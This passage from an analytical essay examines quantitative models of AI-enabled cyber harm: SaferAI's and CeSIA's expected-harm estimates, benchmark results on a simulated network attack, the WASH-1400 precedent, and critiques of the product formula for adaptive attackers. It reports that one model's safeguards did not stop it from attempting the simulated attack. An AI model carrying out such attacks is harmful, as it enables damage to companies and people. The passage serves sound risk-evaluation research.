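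Stated numbers also help people find where they disagree. Suppose two analysts both expect 50 attempts a year and $1 million of damage from each success, but one puts the chance of success at 2% and the other at 40%. Their totals are $1 million and $20 million a year, and they can see that they should look for evidence about the chance of success. If both had called the risk "low", they might not have noticed the difference. When analysts agree on every factor but not on the total, their dispute is about the structure of the model, for example whether it ignores the improvements that companies make after a wave of attacks.

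Murray and colleagues tested whether reviewers can catch bad numbers. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person and doesn't show that reviewers would catch mistakes that they and the modellers share.

A numerical prediction can also be checked against what happens. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold and yearly losses do not rise, its makers have reason to recheck their estimates. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This check works best for common harms. Suppose that AI raises the probability of a catastrophic attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 a year. The chance of ten years without one falls only from about 99% to 90%, so a decade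 without an attack would provide little evidence about which figure was right.

For some decisions, an upper limit on the risk is enough. McGill and colleagues suggest starting with pessimistic estimates and stopping if the resulting risk is acceptable. If a site will never face more than two attempts a year, each with at most a 1% chance of success and at most $10 million of damage, its expected harm cannot exceed $200,000 a year. This holds even if the factors rise and fall together, provided the limits remain true after attackers have reacted to the defences.

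### The nuclear precedent

Supporters of numerical AI models often point to WASH-1400, the 1975 study of reactor accidents led by Norman Rasmussen. A 1957 government study had estimated how much harm a large accident could do, but nobody then thought it possible to estimate the probability. No commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, so Rasmussen's team had no direct record to use. They traced the combinations of failed parts and human errors that could lead to a core melt, and combined the probabilities of those failures and errors.

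The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* attributes the study's harsh reception partly to unsound comparisons with other risks, incomplete data and flawed calculations. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound but much of the execution poor. They could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain its margins of error were too narrow. One reason was the study's weak treatment of common causes of failure, such as an earthquake that disables several safety systems at once.

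Explicit numbers let the reviewers catch particular mistakes that they could not have caught in a verbal assurance. WASH-1400 had concluded that if radioactive strontium from an accident seeped through groundwater into a fairly small river, its concentration would stay well below the permitted maximum. Lewis and colleagues redid the calculation with the study's own figures and got ten times the limit for drinking water.

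They also called the study "inscrutable", because readers found it very hard to follow a calculation from beginning to end. One reviewer's company counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and judged that 34 remained in the final version. For checking to work, the study therefore had to show its working as well as its numbers, and its staff had to act on what critics found.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and that its margins of error were 13 times too small. Critics and defenders thus agreed that the study had been overconfident, but they still disagreed about whether anyone could tell if its total was too high or too low.

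In January 1979 the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. The commission still supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, and it allowed staff to use the study's estimates to compare designs if they took the criticisms into account.

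This history weakens one of SaferAI's arguments. Murray and colleagues want numbers partly so that people can compare AI with better understood industries and set limits like those in aviation. US regulators, for example, require that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once per billion flight hours. But comparison with other dangers was among the least successful uses of WASH-1400. The study was announced with the claim that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. That ratio depended on the total that the commission later came to distrust.

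The study did better at finding weak points. It found that a check valve problem contributed most to the probability of a core melt in one type of reactor, and the industry had dealt with that problem by 1978. It also identified small coolant leaks and human error as important causes of accidents. Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that regulators had not adjusted their priorities accordingly. About six months later, a small coolant leak and human error contributed to the accident that destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. Wellock (2011) recounts in *The Reactor Safety Study* that commissions investigating the accident called for more risk assessment, and that by 1982 the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered the method important for licensing, new designs and research.

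One accident cannot confirm a set of probabilities, but it does support the idea that a calculation can direct attention to the right places even when its total is unreliable. This is less certain for attacks because an attacker, unlike a faulty valve, can read the study and choose a different target.

### The list of factors and the multiplication

The case for the formula rests on two easily confused claims. The first is that threat, vulnerability and consequence are the right factors to consider. The second is that analysts can estimate them separately and multiply the results. The first claim is hard to dispute, because an attack does harm only if someone attempts it, it succeeds and there is something to damage.

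McGill and colleagues accept the first claim without relying on the second. In their formula, the multiplication sign stands for the Cartesian product, meaning every combination of threat, vulnerability and consequence. They first list all the plausible attacks on a site and estimate the damage and the chance of success for each. They then estimate how likely each attack is, based on how attractive it would look to an adversary. If the owners strengthen the main gate, an attack through the back fence becomes relatively more attractive and its estimated probability rises. The analysts still combine all three factors to get the risk, but they no longer estimate threat on its own.

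Several of the formula's benefits come from listing the factors and don't require multiplying them. RAND uses the list to match remedies to factors: intelligence work reduces threat, detection and stronger buildings reduce vulnerability, and emergency services reduce consequences. An AI company could use the same list to notice that it had tested its model's skills but never asked who might use them.

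An expected total also depends on the second claim. Murray and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the covariance between the number of actors and the chance of success, although better odds would probably attract more actors. Suppose a new model is equally likely to give attackers a 1% or a 3% chance of success, and that 50 actors would each try once in the first case and 150 in the second. The expected number of successful attacks is the average of 0.5 and 4.5, or 2.5. Multiplying the average number of actors by the average chance of success gives 100 × 0.02 = 2, which is a fifth too low.

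## Two published models that multiply to estimate AI-enabled cyber harm

SaferAI and CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, have both used the product formula to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cybercrime. Cyberattacks are common, so analysts can draw on past cases for some of the factors. But criminals rarely reveal failed attempts, and victims often don't disclose attacks. SaferAI filled the gaps mainly with estimates from experts and from a language model imitating experts. CeSIA mostly assumed values that fit an estimate of worldwide losses.

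### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied SaferAI's method to nine kinds of attack. The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a particular kind of attacker, target and method.
2. Split the risk in each scenario into the four factors: actors, attempts per actor, chance of success and harm per success.
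3. Estimate the factors for a baseline in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose test scores that indicate how capable an AI model is.
5. Estimate how each factor would change as those scores rise.
6. Combine the estimates, with their uncertainty, into an expected harm in dollars per year.

The attackers range from amateurs with up to $1,000 to the top cyber units of leading states. The amateurs trick small firms into paying false invoices. Criminal groups steal data, sell stolen passwords, knock websites offline, or use ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) against small or large companies. State-level groups sabotage small or large power utilities, or spy on weapons makers.

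For the baseline, the researchers used case studies and data from police, governments and security companies, mostly from before criminals widely adopted AI. One expert reviewed each scenario. In the scenario of ransomware against small firms, a gang of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in a public web application. The main steps have these baseline probabilities, each assuming that the previous step succeeded:

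| Step | Probability without AI |
|---|---|
| Break into the network | 0.60 |
| Run malicious software | 0.50 |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 0.70 |
| Spread to other machines | 0.65 |
| Lock the files | 0.80 |
| Get the victim to pay | 0.30 |
| All six | 0.033 |

Including steps that attackers almost always complete would lower the result slightly further. The experts thought an AI model that could do the hardest test tasks might raise the chance of breaking in to nearly 1. That change alone would raise the chance of completing all six steps to about 0.055. The calculation treats every step as either a success or a failure, so it can't represent an attacker who steals only half the data.

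### From test scores to a range of harm

Murray and colleagues measured AI capability with two sets of hacking tasks. Cybench contains about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them. For each factor, they asked experts to imagine an AI model that could solve a certain task and all the easier ones. The experts estimated, for example, how many gangs would attack, or how often a gang would break in.

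Real models don't solve tasks strictly from easiest to hardest. In the best BountyBench result the researchers knew of, an OpenAI coding agent solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the fourteen easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them. Counting solved tasks would have set its level at five.

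The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine estimated only the ransomware scenario for small firms. Each made 50 estimates, because there were ten factors and five difficulty levels per test. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, including a malware specialist and an intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

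The researchers then linked the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events that influence it. They fitted a curve to each estimate to show how likely different values were. For quantities such as the number of actors, the curve's average is:

Mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of expected yearly harm. In their general account of the method, Murray and colleagues give an example of the kind of claim this supports: if a model scores above a certain level, they can be 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year.

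The distribution describes uncertainty about the average loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say that experts find it hard to account for rare, extreme losses when they estimate an average.

### What SaferAI found

With the best AI of late 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase. Expected harm fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage.

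Claude's explanation for the falls was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Another possible explanation is that Claude often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the average even when the most likely value goes up. Suppose the baseline ransom is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $12 million. Its mean is (1 + 4 × 2 + 12) / 6 = $3.5 million. If Claude estimates that the ransom with AI is most likely $2.2 million, with a range of $1.5 million to $3 million, the mean falls by more than a third, to about $2.2 million, even though the most likely ransom has risen by a tenth. Murray and colleagues saw the same effect on single factors in several other scenarios, so some of the increases may be too small.

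They also measured how much each factor contributed to the increase in harm, using logarithms to turn the product of the factors into a sum. For example, if the number of actors doubles and the chance of success rises by 50%, harm triples. The number of actors accounts for ln 2 / ln 3 = 63% of the increase, and the chance of success accounts for 37%. No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios, but the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. A company that tested only whether its model makes attacks more likely to succeed could therefore miss much of the added harm.

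The nine human experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas the number of gangs has no such limit. Some experts estimating that number argued that the main obstacle to joining the ransomware business isn't technical. For example, LockBit, a group that supplied ransomware to other criminals, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts thought that new gangs could start independently with old ransomware code.

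The probability of getting the victim to pay was among those the experts disagreed about most, because nobody knew whether an AI model that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating. Estimates of the probability of spreading to other machines also varied widely. Some answers seem to be mistakes rather than disagreement. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing.

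Human experts and Claude both estimated the small-firm ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the harm per success were each 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower. In the full model, the humans' estimate of the increase in harm was in places more than ten times Claude's. The results for the other eight scenarios could therefore be far too low, although this comparison doesn't show whose estimates were closer to the truth.

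Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the results could help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. That would work if Claude's estimates were too low by a similar proportion in every scenario, but the researchers could compare them with human estimates in only one scenario.

The model also assumes that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities and that defenders do not improve. The researchers left out safeguards because determined users could still get around them. They suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. Entirely new kinds of attack are harder to include. If no amateurs currently attack uranium-processing plants, the baseline number of actors is zero, so any percentage increase still gives zero.

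### CeSIA's expected-harm model

CeSIA's model is meant to put different companies' thresholds on a common scale. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need with two models released in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

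Anterola and colleagues write the product formula for each attack pathway as E[H] = N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability of success and h the harm per success. To find the harm due to AI, they subtract a baseline without AI from each pathway and add up the differences:

Added harm = sum over pathways of (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

They divide cybercrime into ten pathways across five actor tiers. In the baseline, criminals make 80 million attempts a year to steal login details by phishing. One in ten succeeds and does $10,000 of damage, for a total of $80 billion. A model like Mythos Preview, available to the public, is assumed to add 20% more attempts, of which 12% succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion. The same calculation for all ten pathways gives:

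| Attackers | Harm without AI per year | Harm added by AI per year |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill, high-volume (two lowest tiers) | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Skilled groups attacking large companies (middle tier) | $150 billion | $18.00 billion |
| The most capable groups, including states (two highest tiers) | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.90 billion |

The phishing calculation counts only the additional attempts. The formula with the subtraction would also count any increase in the success of the original 80 million attempts. If existing attackers in the three lower tiers adopted AI and did as well as the new ones, those tiers would add about $164 billion a year, rather than the $67.65 billion in the table.

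Better defences would lower the estimate. Anterola and colleagues assume no defensive gains from AI in their central estimate, although they think defenders' AI is most mature against low-skill attacks, which account for most of the added harm. If it prevented 25%, 50% or 75% of the added harm from those attacks, the total would fall to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion or $30.7 billion. Preventing all of it would leave about $18.25 billion. They call the central estimate an upper bound because it omits these defensive gains. That is too strong, because it also omits gains by existing attackers, and they warn that automated attacks could raise the number of attempts far more than they assume.

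### Where the $67.9 billion comes from

Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti estimated the $500 billion baseline by combining a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for worldwide security spending. Their 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Since every result scales with the baseline, this uncertainty alone means the added harm could be anywhere from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report an attack.

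Anterola and colleagues chose the number of attempts, chance of success and harm per success for each pathway so that the ten pathways would add up to $500 billion. Many other combinations would give the same total, and some lead to very different estimates of the harm AI adds. If there were 160 million phishing attempts a year and 5% succeeded, phishing would still cost $80 billion without AI. If AI increased attempts by 20% and 12% of the extra attempts succeeded, it would add $38.4 billion, twice as much as with the paper's numbers.

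The baseline total also includes companies' security spending. Fitting the pathways to that total spreads this spending over successful attacks, so each additional success adds security spending to the estimate. That may be roughly right if companies respond to attacks by buying more protection, but the paper doesn't test it.

The paper's main conclusion rests on a comparison with $1 billion a year, a reference level taken from California's AI law. The estimated added harm from public access to a model like Mythos Preview exceeds that level even with the lowest baseline. The paper notes that the law's figure applies to a single incident, whereas its own estimate adds up millions of mostly small ones. The threshold is also very low for a yearly total, since AI would reach it by adding just 0.2% to annual harm of $500 billion.

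The comparison also does little to distinguish between AI models. The added harm would be $55.9 billion at GPT-5.5's level and still $49.9 billion for an older model that never completed the simulated attack, because the assumed values for low-skill attacks don't change with the test score. A regulator could not use these totals to decide which of the three models needed stronger safeguards.

Under the paper's proposed rule, which doesn't depend on the dollar figures, a model would need stronger safeguards once its completion rate on the simulated attack was distinguishable from zero, with a fixed number of attempts and a fixed computing budget. The rate meets this test when the lower end of its exact confidence interval is above zero, which in practice would require only one successful attempt.

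### Measured, elicited and assumed inputs

| Input | SaferAI | CeSIA |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without AI | Historical data and expert review | Published estimate of the total; assumed split between pathways |
| AI capability | Measured on two sets of hacking tasks | Measured on a simulated attack |
| Number of attempts with AI | Elicited from people for one scenario and from Claude for eight | Assumed |
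| Chance of success with AI | Elicited in the same way | Taken from the simulated attack for two pathways; assumed for eight |
| Harm per success with AI | Elicited in the same way | Assumed to stay the same |
| Safeguards | Assumed to have no effect | Assumed multiplier for each release condition |
| Better defences | Left out | Left out of the central figure; assumed reductions tested separately |

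SaferAI's researchers give ranges with their estimates and carry those ranges through to the result. Anterola and colleagues calculate with single values and leave ranges for later work. They describe their figures as illustrative and say nobody should base release decisions on them without independent checks.

The only measured success rate in CeSIA's model is uncertain because it rests on just 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 6 of them, which the model treats as a 0.6 chance that an AI-assisted attack on a large company succeeds. An exact 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.26 to 0.88, which would put the model's total anywhere from about $58 billion to $76 billion.

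The simulated attack also starts after the intruder has got into the network. If 60% of attempts get that far, as in SaferAI's baseline for small firms, the overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the total falls to $60.7 billion. This correction is needed only if the assumed number of attempts includes those that never get into the network, which the paper leaves unclear.

When Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the separate steps, mostly borrowed from SaferAI's scenario for small firms, they get 0.084 instead of 0.6. Using the lower number would reduce the estimated harm from skilled groups from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. They treat the sevenfold gap as an open question. Part of the explanation may be that the borrowed probabilities describe attacks without AI. But multiplying the steps also gives a lower number than their baseline without AI, 0.037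 instead of 0.20 for ransomware against small firms.

### Newer scores on the simulated attack

"The Last Ones" has 32 steps across a network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a newer version of Mythos Preview the same 6 out of 10, but gives GPT-5.5 3 out of 10, where CeSIA uses 2. Using 3 instead of 2 would raise GPT-5.5's total from $55.9 billion to $58.9 billion.

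Other models had slightly exceeded CeSIA's highest score by the summer of 2026. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly reported that four publicly released models had completed the attack, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average, compared with the 22 that CeSIA lists for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot planned to release with downloadable weights, completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Under CeSIA's proposed rule, that one completion would call for stronger safeguards.

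These scores may overstate what the models could do to a real company, because the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They may also understate it, because AISI expects performance to keep improving with more computing power than its tests allowed.

Later models have improved on other cyber tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the OpenAI model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 27% to 59% on CyScenarioBench, and from 17% to 39% on the hard challenges in FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware without planted flaws. Neither score can replace the 0.6 in CeSIA's formula, because the tasks are different.

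SaferAI's assessment of the best AI is even older. It relies partly on Cybench, which Anterola and colleagues rejected as a measure because the best models already solved about 93% of it. SaferAI also estimated the harm from AI that could solve every task in its tests, and those higher estimates are now more relevant for the factors tied to Cybench.

Newer scores on the simulated attack make little difference to CeSIA's total. Completing it in seven of ten attempts would raise the total from $67.9 billion to $70.9 billion, and a perfect score would raise it to $79.9 billion. Doubling the assumed increase in low-skill attacks would raise it to $117.6 billion. Evidence on how many more of these attacks criminals launch with AI would therefore improve the estimate more than running the simulated attack again.

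## The objection that attackers choose after learning about defences

Real attackers can change their plans after learning about analysts' estimates or the defences built in response, but the attackers in SaferAI's and CeSIA's models never do. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that the product formula can therefore lead officials to waste money on the wrong defence or even make attacks more likely.

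Brown and Cox were answering Barry Ezell and colleagues, who wrote in 2010 that a probability depends on the analyst's knowledge in the same way for terrorism as for natural hazards and engineered systems. Brown and Cox see a basic difference. An earthquake strikes regardless of what anyone has predicted, but a terrorist group may study the defenders' predictions, or do its own research, before it decides what to do.

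### Estimates that change the threat

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and a terrorist group gets hold of the ranking. The group avoids the top two because the defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they look too unlikely to succeed. It chooses the third, so the attacks the experts thought most likely will not happen. If the experts guess the group's rule and move the third attack to the top, another attack becomes third and the group chooses that one instead, so no ranking that the group can read will put the right attack first.

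An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. A group that has little idea which attacks would work may attempt whichever one the defenders rank as most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then correctly predict what the group attempts, and Brown and Cox point out that a random number generator would do as well as the experts. But the ranking can still be wrong about which attacks would succeed. If the experts mistakenly put a very hard attack at the top, the group will attempt it and probably fail.

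The chance of success also depends on how long attackers are willing to wait. Suppose the chance changes from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An attacker who strikes whenever it is at least 0.5 will attack on half of all days and succeed 75% of the time, for about 137 successes a year. One who waits until it is at least 0.9 will attack on a tenth of days and succeed 95% of the time, for about 35 successes a year. An analyst who averaged over all days would report a vulnerability of 0.5, which is too low for both attackers. Multiplying threat by vulnerability is still correct if both describe the same attacker, but analysts can't work out from the formula how patient that attacker is.

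Attackers might even use the defenders' figure to decide when to attack. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who treats the official vulnerability as an upper limit, considers every lower value equally likely, and attacks once the chance of success reaches half the official figure. If the defenders publish 0.4, the attack comes at 0.2, and if they then correct the figure to 0.2, it comes at 0.1, so their estimate is still twice the value that triggers an attack.

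### Two plans and one budget

Defenders could avoid some of these problems by keeping their estimates secret. Brown and Cox's main example shows that secrecy isn't enough.

A group can afford to carry out one of two plans. The group and the defenders both know that plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6. If the defenders did nothing, a successful attack of either kind would kill a million people. The defenders can afford either to guard heavily against one plan, which would cut the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000, or to guard lightly against both, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000. These measures don't change the chance of success. The group cares only about succeeding, so it picks plan B, which is more likely to work.

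A standard analysis predicts that the group will choose B and recommends guarding heavily against it, which saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Guarding lightly against both saves an average of 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000. This advice is correct if the group cannot learn more before it attacks.

Now suppose the group can find out beforehand whether B will work. With probability 0.6 it learns B will succeed, and goes ahead. With probability 0.4 it learns B will fail and tries A instead, which succeeds with probability 0.3. Heavy guards against B still save 540,000 lives but do nothing against A. Light guards against both save 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives.

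The group may also be able to research both plans. If it prefers A when both would work, it attempts A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The rest of the time it knows that neither would work and doesn't attack.

| What the group can learn first | Probability it attempts A | Probability it attempts B | Lives saved by guarding B heavily | Lives saved by guarding both lightly |
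|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 378,000 | 576,000 |

Once the group can research B, the best defence changes from guarding B heavily to guarding both plans lightly, although the starting probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 stay the same. The threat from plan A can be 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on what the group is able to learn. (Brown and Cox's own summary gives 1 in place of 0, which is a slip.)

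Attackers' research affects vulnerability as well as threat. A group that can investigate B attempts it only when it will work, so B's success rate among attempts is 1 rather than 0.6. An analyst who corrected the threat but kept the old vulnerabilities would expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48 successful attacks. The correct figure is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72.

Research that reveals less might not change the attackers' choice. Suppose the group could learn only that B's chance of success is either 0.4 or 0.8, and that A's is either 0.25 or 0.35. B would still be the better choice in every case, and heavy guards against B would still be the best defence. So analysts don't need to know everything that attackers know, as long as they can tell whether attackers might learn something that would change their plans.

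They often can't tell. Brown and Cox recommend listing all the attack probabilities that fit what the defenders know and choosing the defence with the lowest expected loss in the worst case. This rule favours guarding both lightly, which leaves between 120,000 and 144,000 expected deaths across the three rows of the table, while guarding B heavily leaves between 60,000 and 342,000.

An analyst who is willing to guess at the group's abilities can also find the better defence by averaging. If the group can either learn nothing or research both plans, light guards save more lives on average whenever the probability that it can research both is above about 23%. The analyst can therefore still use probabilities in this example, provided that the model includes the attackers' research. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can include it, for instance with a decision tree, and object to leaving it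 out.

The example doesn't support their conclusion that the risk is lowest when the group can research both plans. They reason that only then might the group not attack at all, and the probability of an attempt does fall from 1 to 0.72. But every attempt now succeeds, so the probability of a successful attack rises from 0.6 to 0.72, and expected deaths without any defences rise from 600,000 to 720,000. Their related advice is sounder, that defenders may deter attacks by showing credibly that they have already looked for weak points and closed them.

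### Ezell's reply

Ezell and Collins (2011) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Letter to the Editor*, and Brown and Cox (2011) answered them point by point in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Ezell called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts, when they estimate the probability of an attack, consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox responded that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they don't have.

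Each side is right about part of the problem. In the two-plan example, an analyst who knows that the group can investigate B will correctly give A a probability of 0.4, without knowing what the group will discover. Ezell's reply covers that case, but it doesn't help if the group has a source inside the target that nobody suspects, because the analyst will then give A a probability of zero. Brown and Cox's invented records of elite and ordinary attackers illustrate the same danger.

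Ezell also complained that "simple toy examples" do not prove that Brown and Cox's methods would scale up to real terrorism risk analysis. Brown and Cox answered that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. That is logically correct, and it rules out any claim that the product always identifies the best defence. But Ezell and colleagues had claimed only that expected consequences are a useful first approximation, and a single counterexample cannot show how often an approximation fails. It also does not show whether the alternatives work on large problems, which seems to be what Ezell was asking.

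The two sides also disagreed about how well experts can forecast. Brown and Cox had cited Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgement* (2005) as evidence that expert probabilities for the actions of other nations, fighters and political leaders tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a US military system for forecasting crises, with standards of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that system, which found that naive models came close to those standards mainly by predicting that the recent past would continue. If 95 of 100 countries stay as peaceful or as violent as they were last year, a forecast of no change will be right 95% of the time, but it will miss every new conflict and be wrong about the five countries that matter most. The evaluation undermines Ezell's example, but it doesn't show how well specialists who follow one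 terrorist group can predict its choice of target.

### The 2008 review of bioterrorism risk

Brown and Ezell had already taken opposite sides over the *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that DHS completed in 2006, which ranked 28 biological agents. DHS's contractor, Battelle, used an event tree, a diagram of possible sequences of events with a probability on each branch. According to the National Academies, experts had to estimate what attackers and defenders would choose at each stage of an 18-stage tree. The attackers' choices included the pathogen and the target.

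Brown belonged to the National Research Council committee that reviewed the assessment in 2008. The committee accepted that probabilities suit natural disasters but saw a fundamental problem in representing terrorists' decisions only as random variables. It wrote that the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input", meaning that analysts should work out which attack would best serve the terrorists and derive the threat from that.

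The National Academies' review chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* adds that the assessment set the probability of each choice independently of the harm it would do, although terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible would base their choices on that harm. The committee also criticised how the assessment handled repeated attacks, arguing that every assumption in the model would change after a first attack, so the old probabilities would not apply to a second.

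In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), Parnell, Borio and colleagues, all members of the committee, used the September 11 attacks to illustrate the problem. Experts using the same method beforehand would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and choosing aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

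Analysts can split a threat into many unlikely scenarios without reducing the total, as long as they add the scenarios up again. A hundred combinations of target and weapon with a probability of 1% each still add up to one attack. The total is wrong if analysts spread the probability over options that the attackers would reject. Suppose one combination would kill 3,000 people and each of the other 99 would kill ten. Equal probabilities give about 40 expected deaths per attack, but a group that can identify the deadliest combination will choose it and kill 3,000.

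DHS (2008) rejected the criticism in a response to a draft of the review. It said that intelligence analysts had discussed the terrorists' objectives and how they make decisions before giving probabilities, so the estimates already allowed for an intelligent adversary. One committee member had defended the idea that estimates could do this at a meeting in 2007. DHS also objected that the committee's alternatives assumed an attacker who always knows which choices will do the most harm. It argued that a biological attack has many complicated steps, and that even the US government could not always predict the consequences after a decade of work on computer models.

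That is a fair objection to assuming a perfectly informed attacker, but the equal-probability estimate can be far too low even if the attacker is poorly informed. If the group in the example finds the deadliest combination only one time in ten and otherwise picks at random, expected deaths are about 336, more than eight times the original estimate. DHS suggested using the consequences that terrorists expect, which may differ from the real ones, but acknowledged that nobody had the data for this.

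DHS had also asked Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, another risk researcher, to poll seven specialists. In their letter, which DHS (2008) attached to its response, they reported that five agreed that event trees and other probabilistic methods are useful for assessing terrorism risk. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using only these methods and wanted to add others. The poll asked about the methods in general, and the specialists did not necessarily know the DHS assessment, so it is weak evidence about whether that assessment was good.

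The committee unanimously concluded that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. Two years later, the National Research Council described DHS's planned changes as incremental, because the agency would still represent intelligent adversaries with estimated probabilities. The Department of Health and Human Services, which prepares the country for biological attacks, had declined to rely on the 2006 and 2008 versions. Its staff had received a document but not the software or data, so they could not test how different medical preparations would change the results.

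### The verdict of 2010

In its 2010 review of DHS's risk methods as a whole, the council called threat, vulnerability and consequence a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking risk into parts. But it judged their product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because the three factors usually depend on each other and a choice that affects one can change the others.

The council thought that analysts could in principle deal with dependence by using conditional probabilities, which they can still multiply. For a given defence d, with one term for each possible attack a, the calculation is:

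Risk under d = sum over attacks of P(a | d) × P(success | a, d) × E(harm | a succeeds, d)

This is RAND's identity with the defence included in every term. It gives the right answer for each row of the two-plan table if the analyst uses the success rates of the attacks that the group would attempt.

Feedback is harder, because the first term changes whenever the defenders do something the attackers can see. Suppose the group in the two-plan example can do no research but can see the guards, and wants to kill as many people as possible. With no defences, it would choose B. If an analyst assumes that choice is fixed, heavy guards against B appear to cut expected deaths to 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000. But the group would respond to those guards by switching to A, which kills 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 300,000 people on average. With light guards against both plans, B remains the group's best choice and expected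 deaths are 120,000. Heavy guards against B therefore appear to halve expected deaths compared with light guards against both, but actually lead to two and a half times as many.

Ezell and von Winterfeldt accept that analysts must reassess the probabilities after introducing a new defence. They give the example of protecting airliners against shoulder-fired missiles, which would strongly discourage terrorists from using such missiles. Reassessment works when there are a few options to compare. But if defenders can adopt any combination of ten measures, experts would have to estimate the threat under 1,024 combinations. Experts would need some rule for how attackers choose, and using one would mean doing what the 2008 committee recommended.

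### Which features carry over to AI misuse

Brown and Cox and the two committees were writing about terrorism. How far their objection applies to AI misuse depends on what misusers can learn about the defences and what they spend or risk in an attempt.

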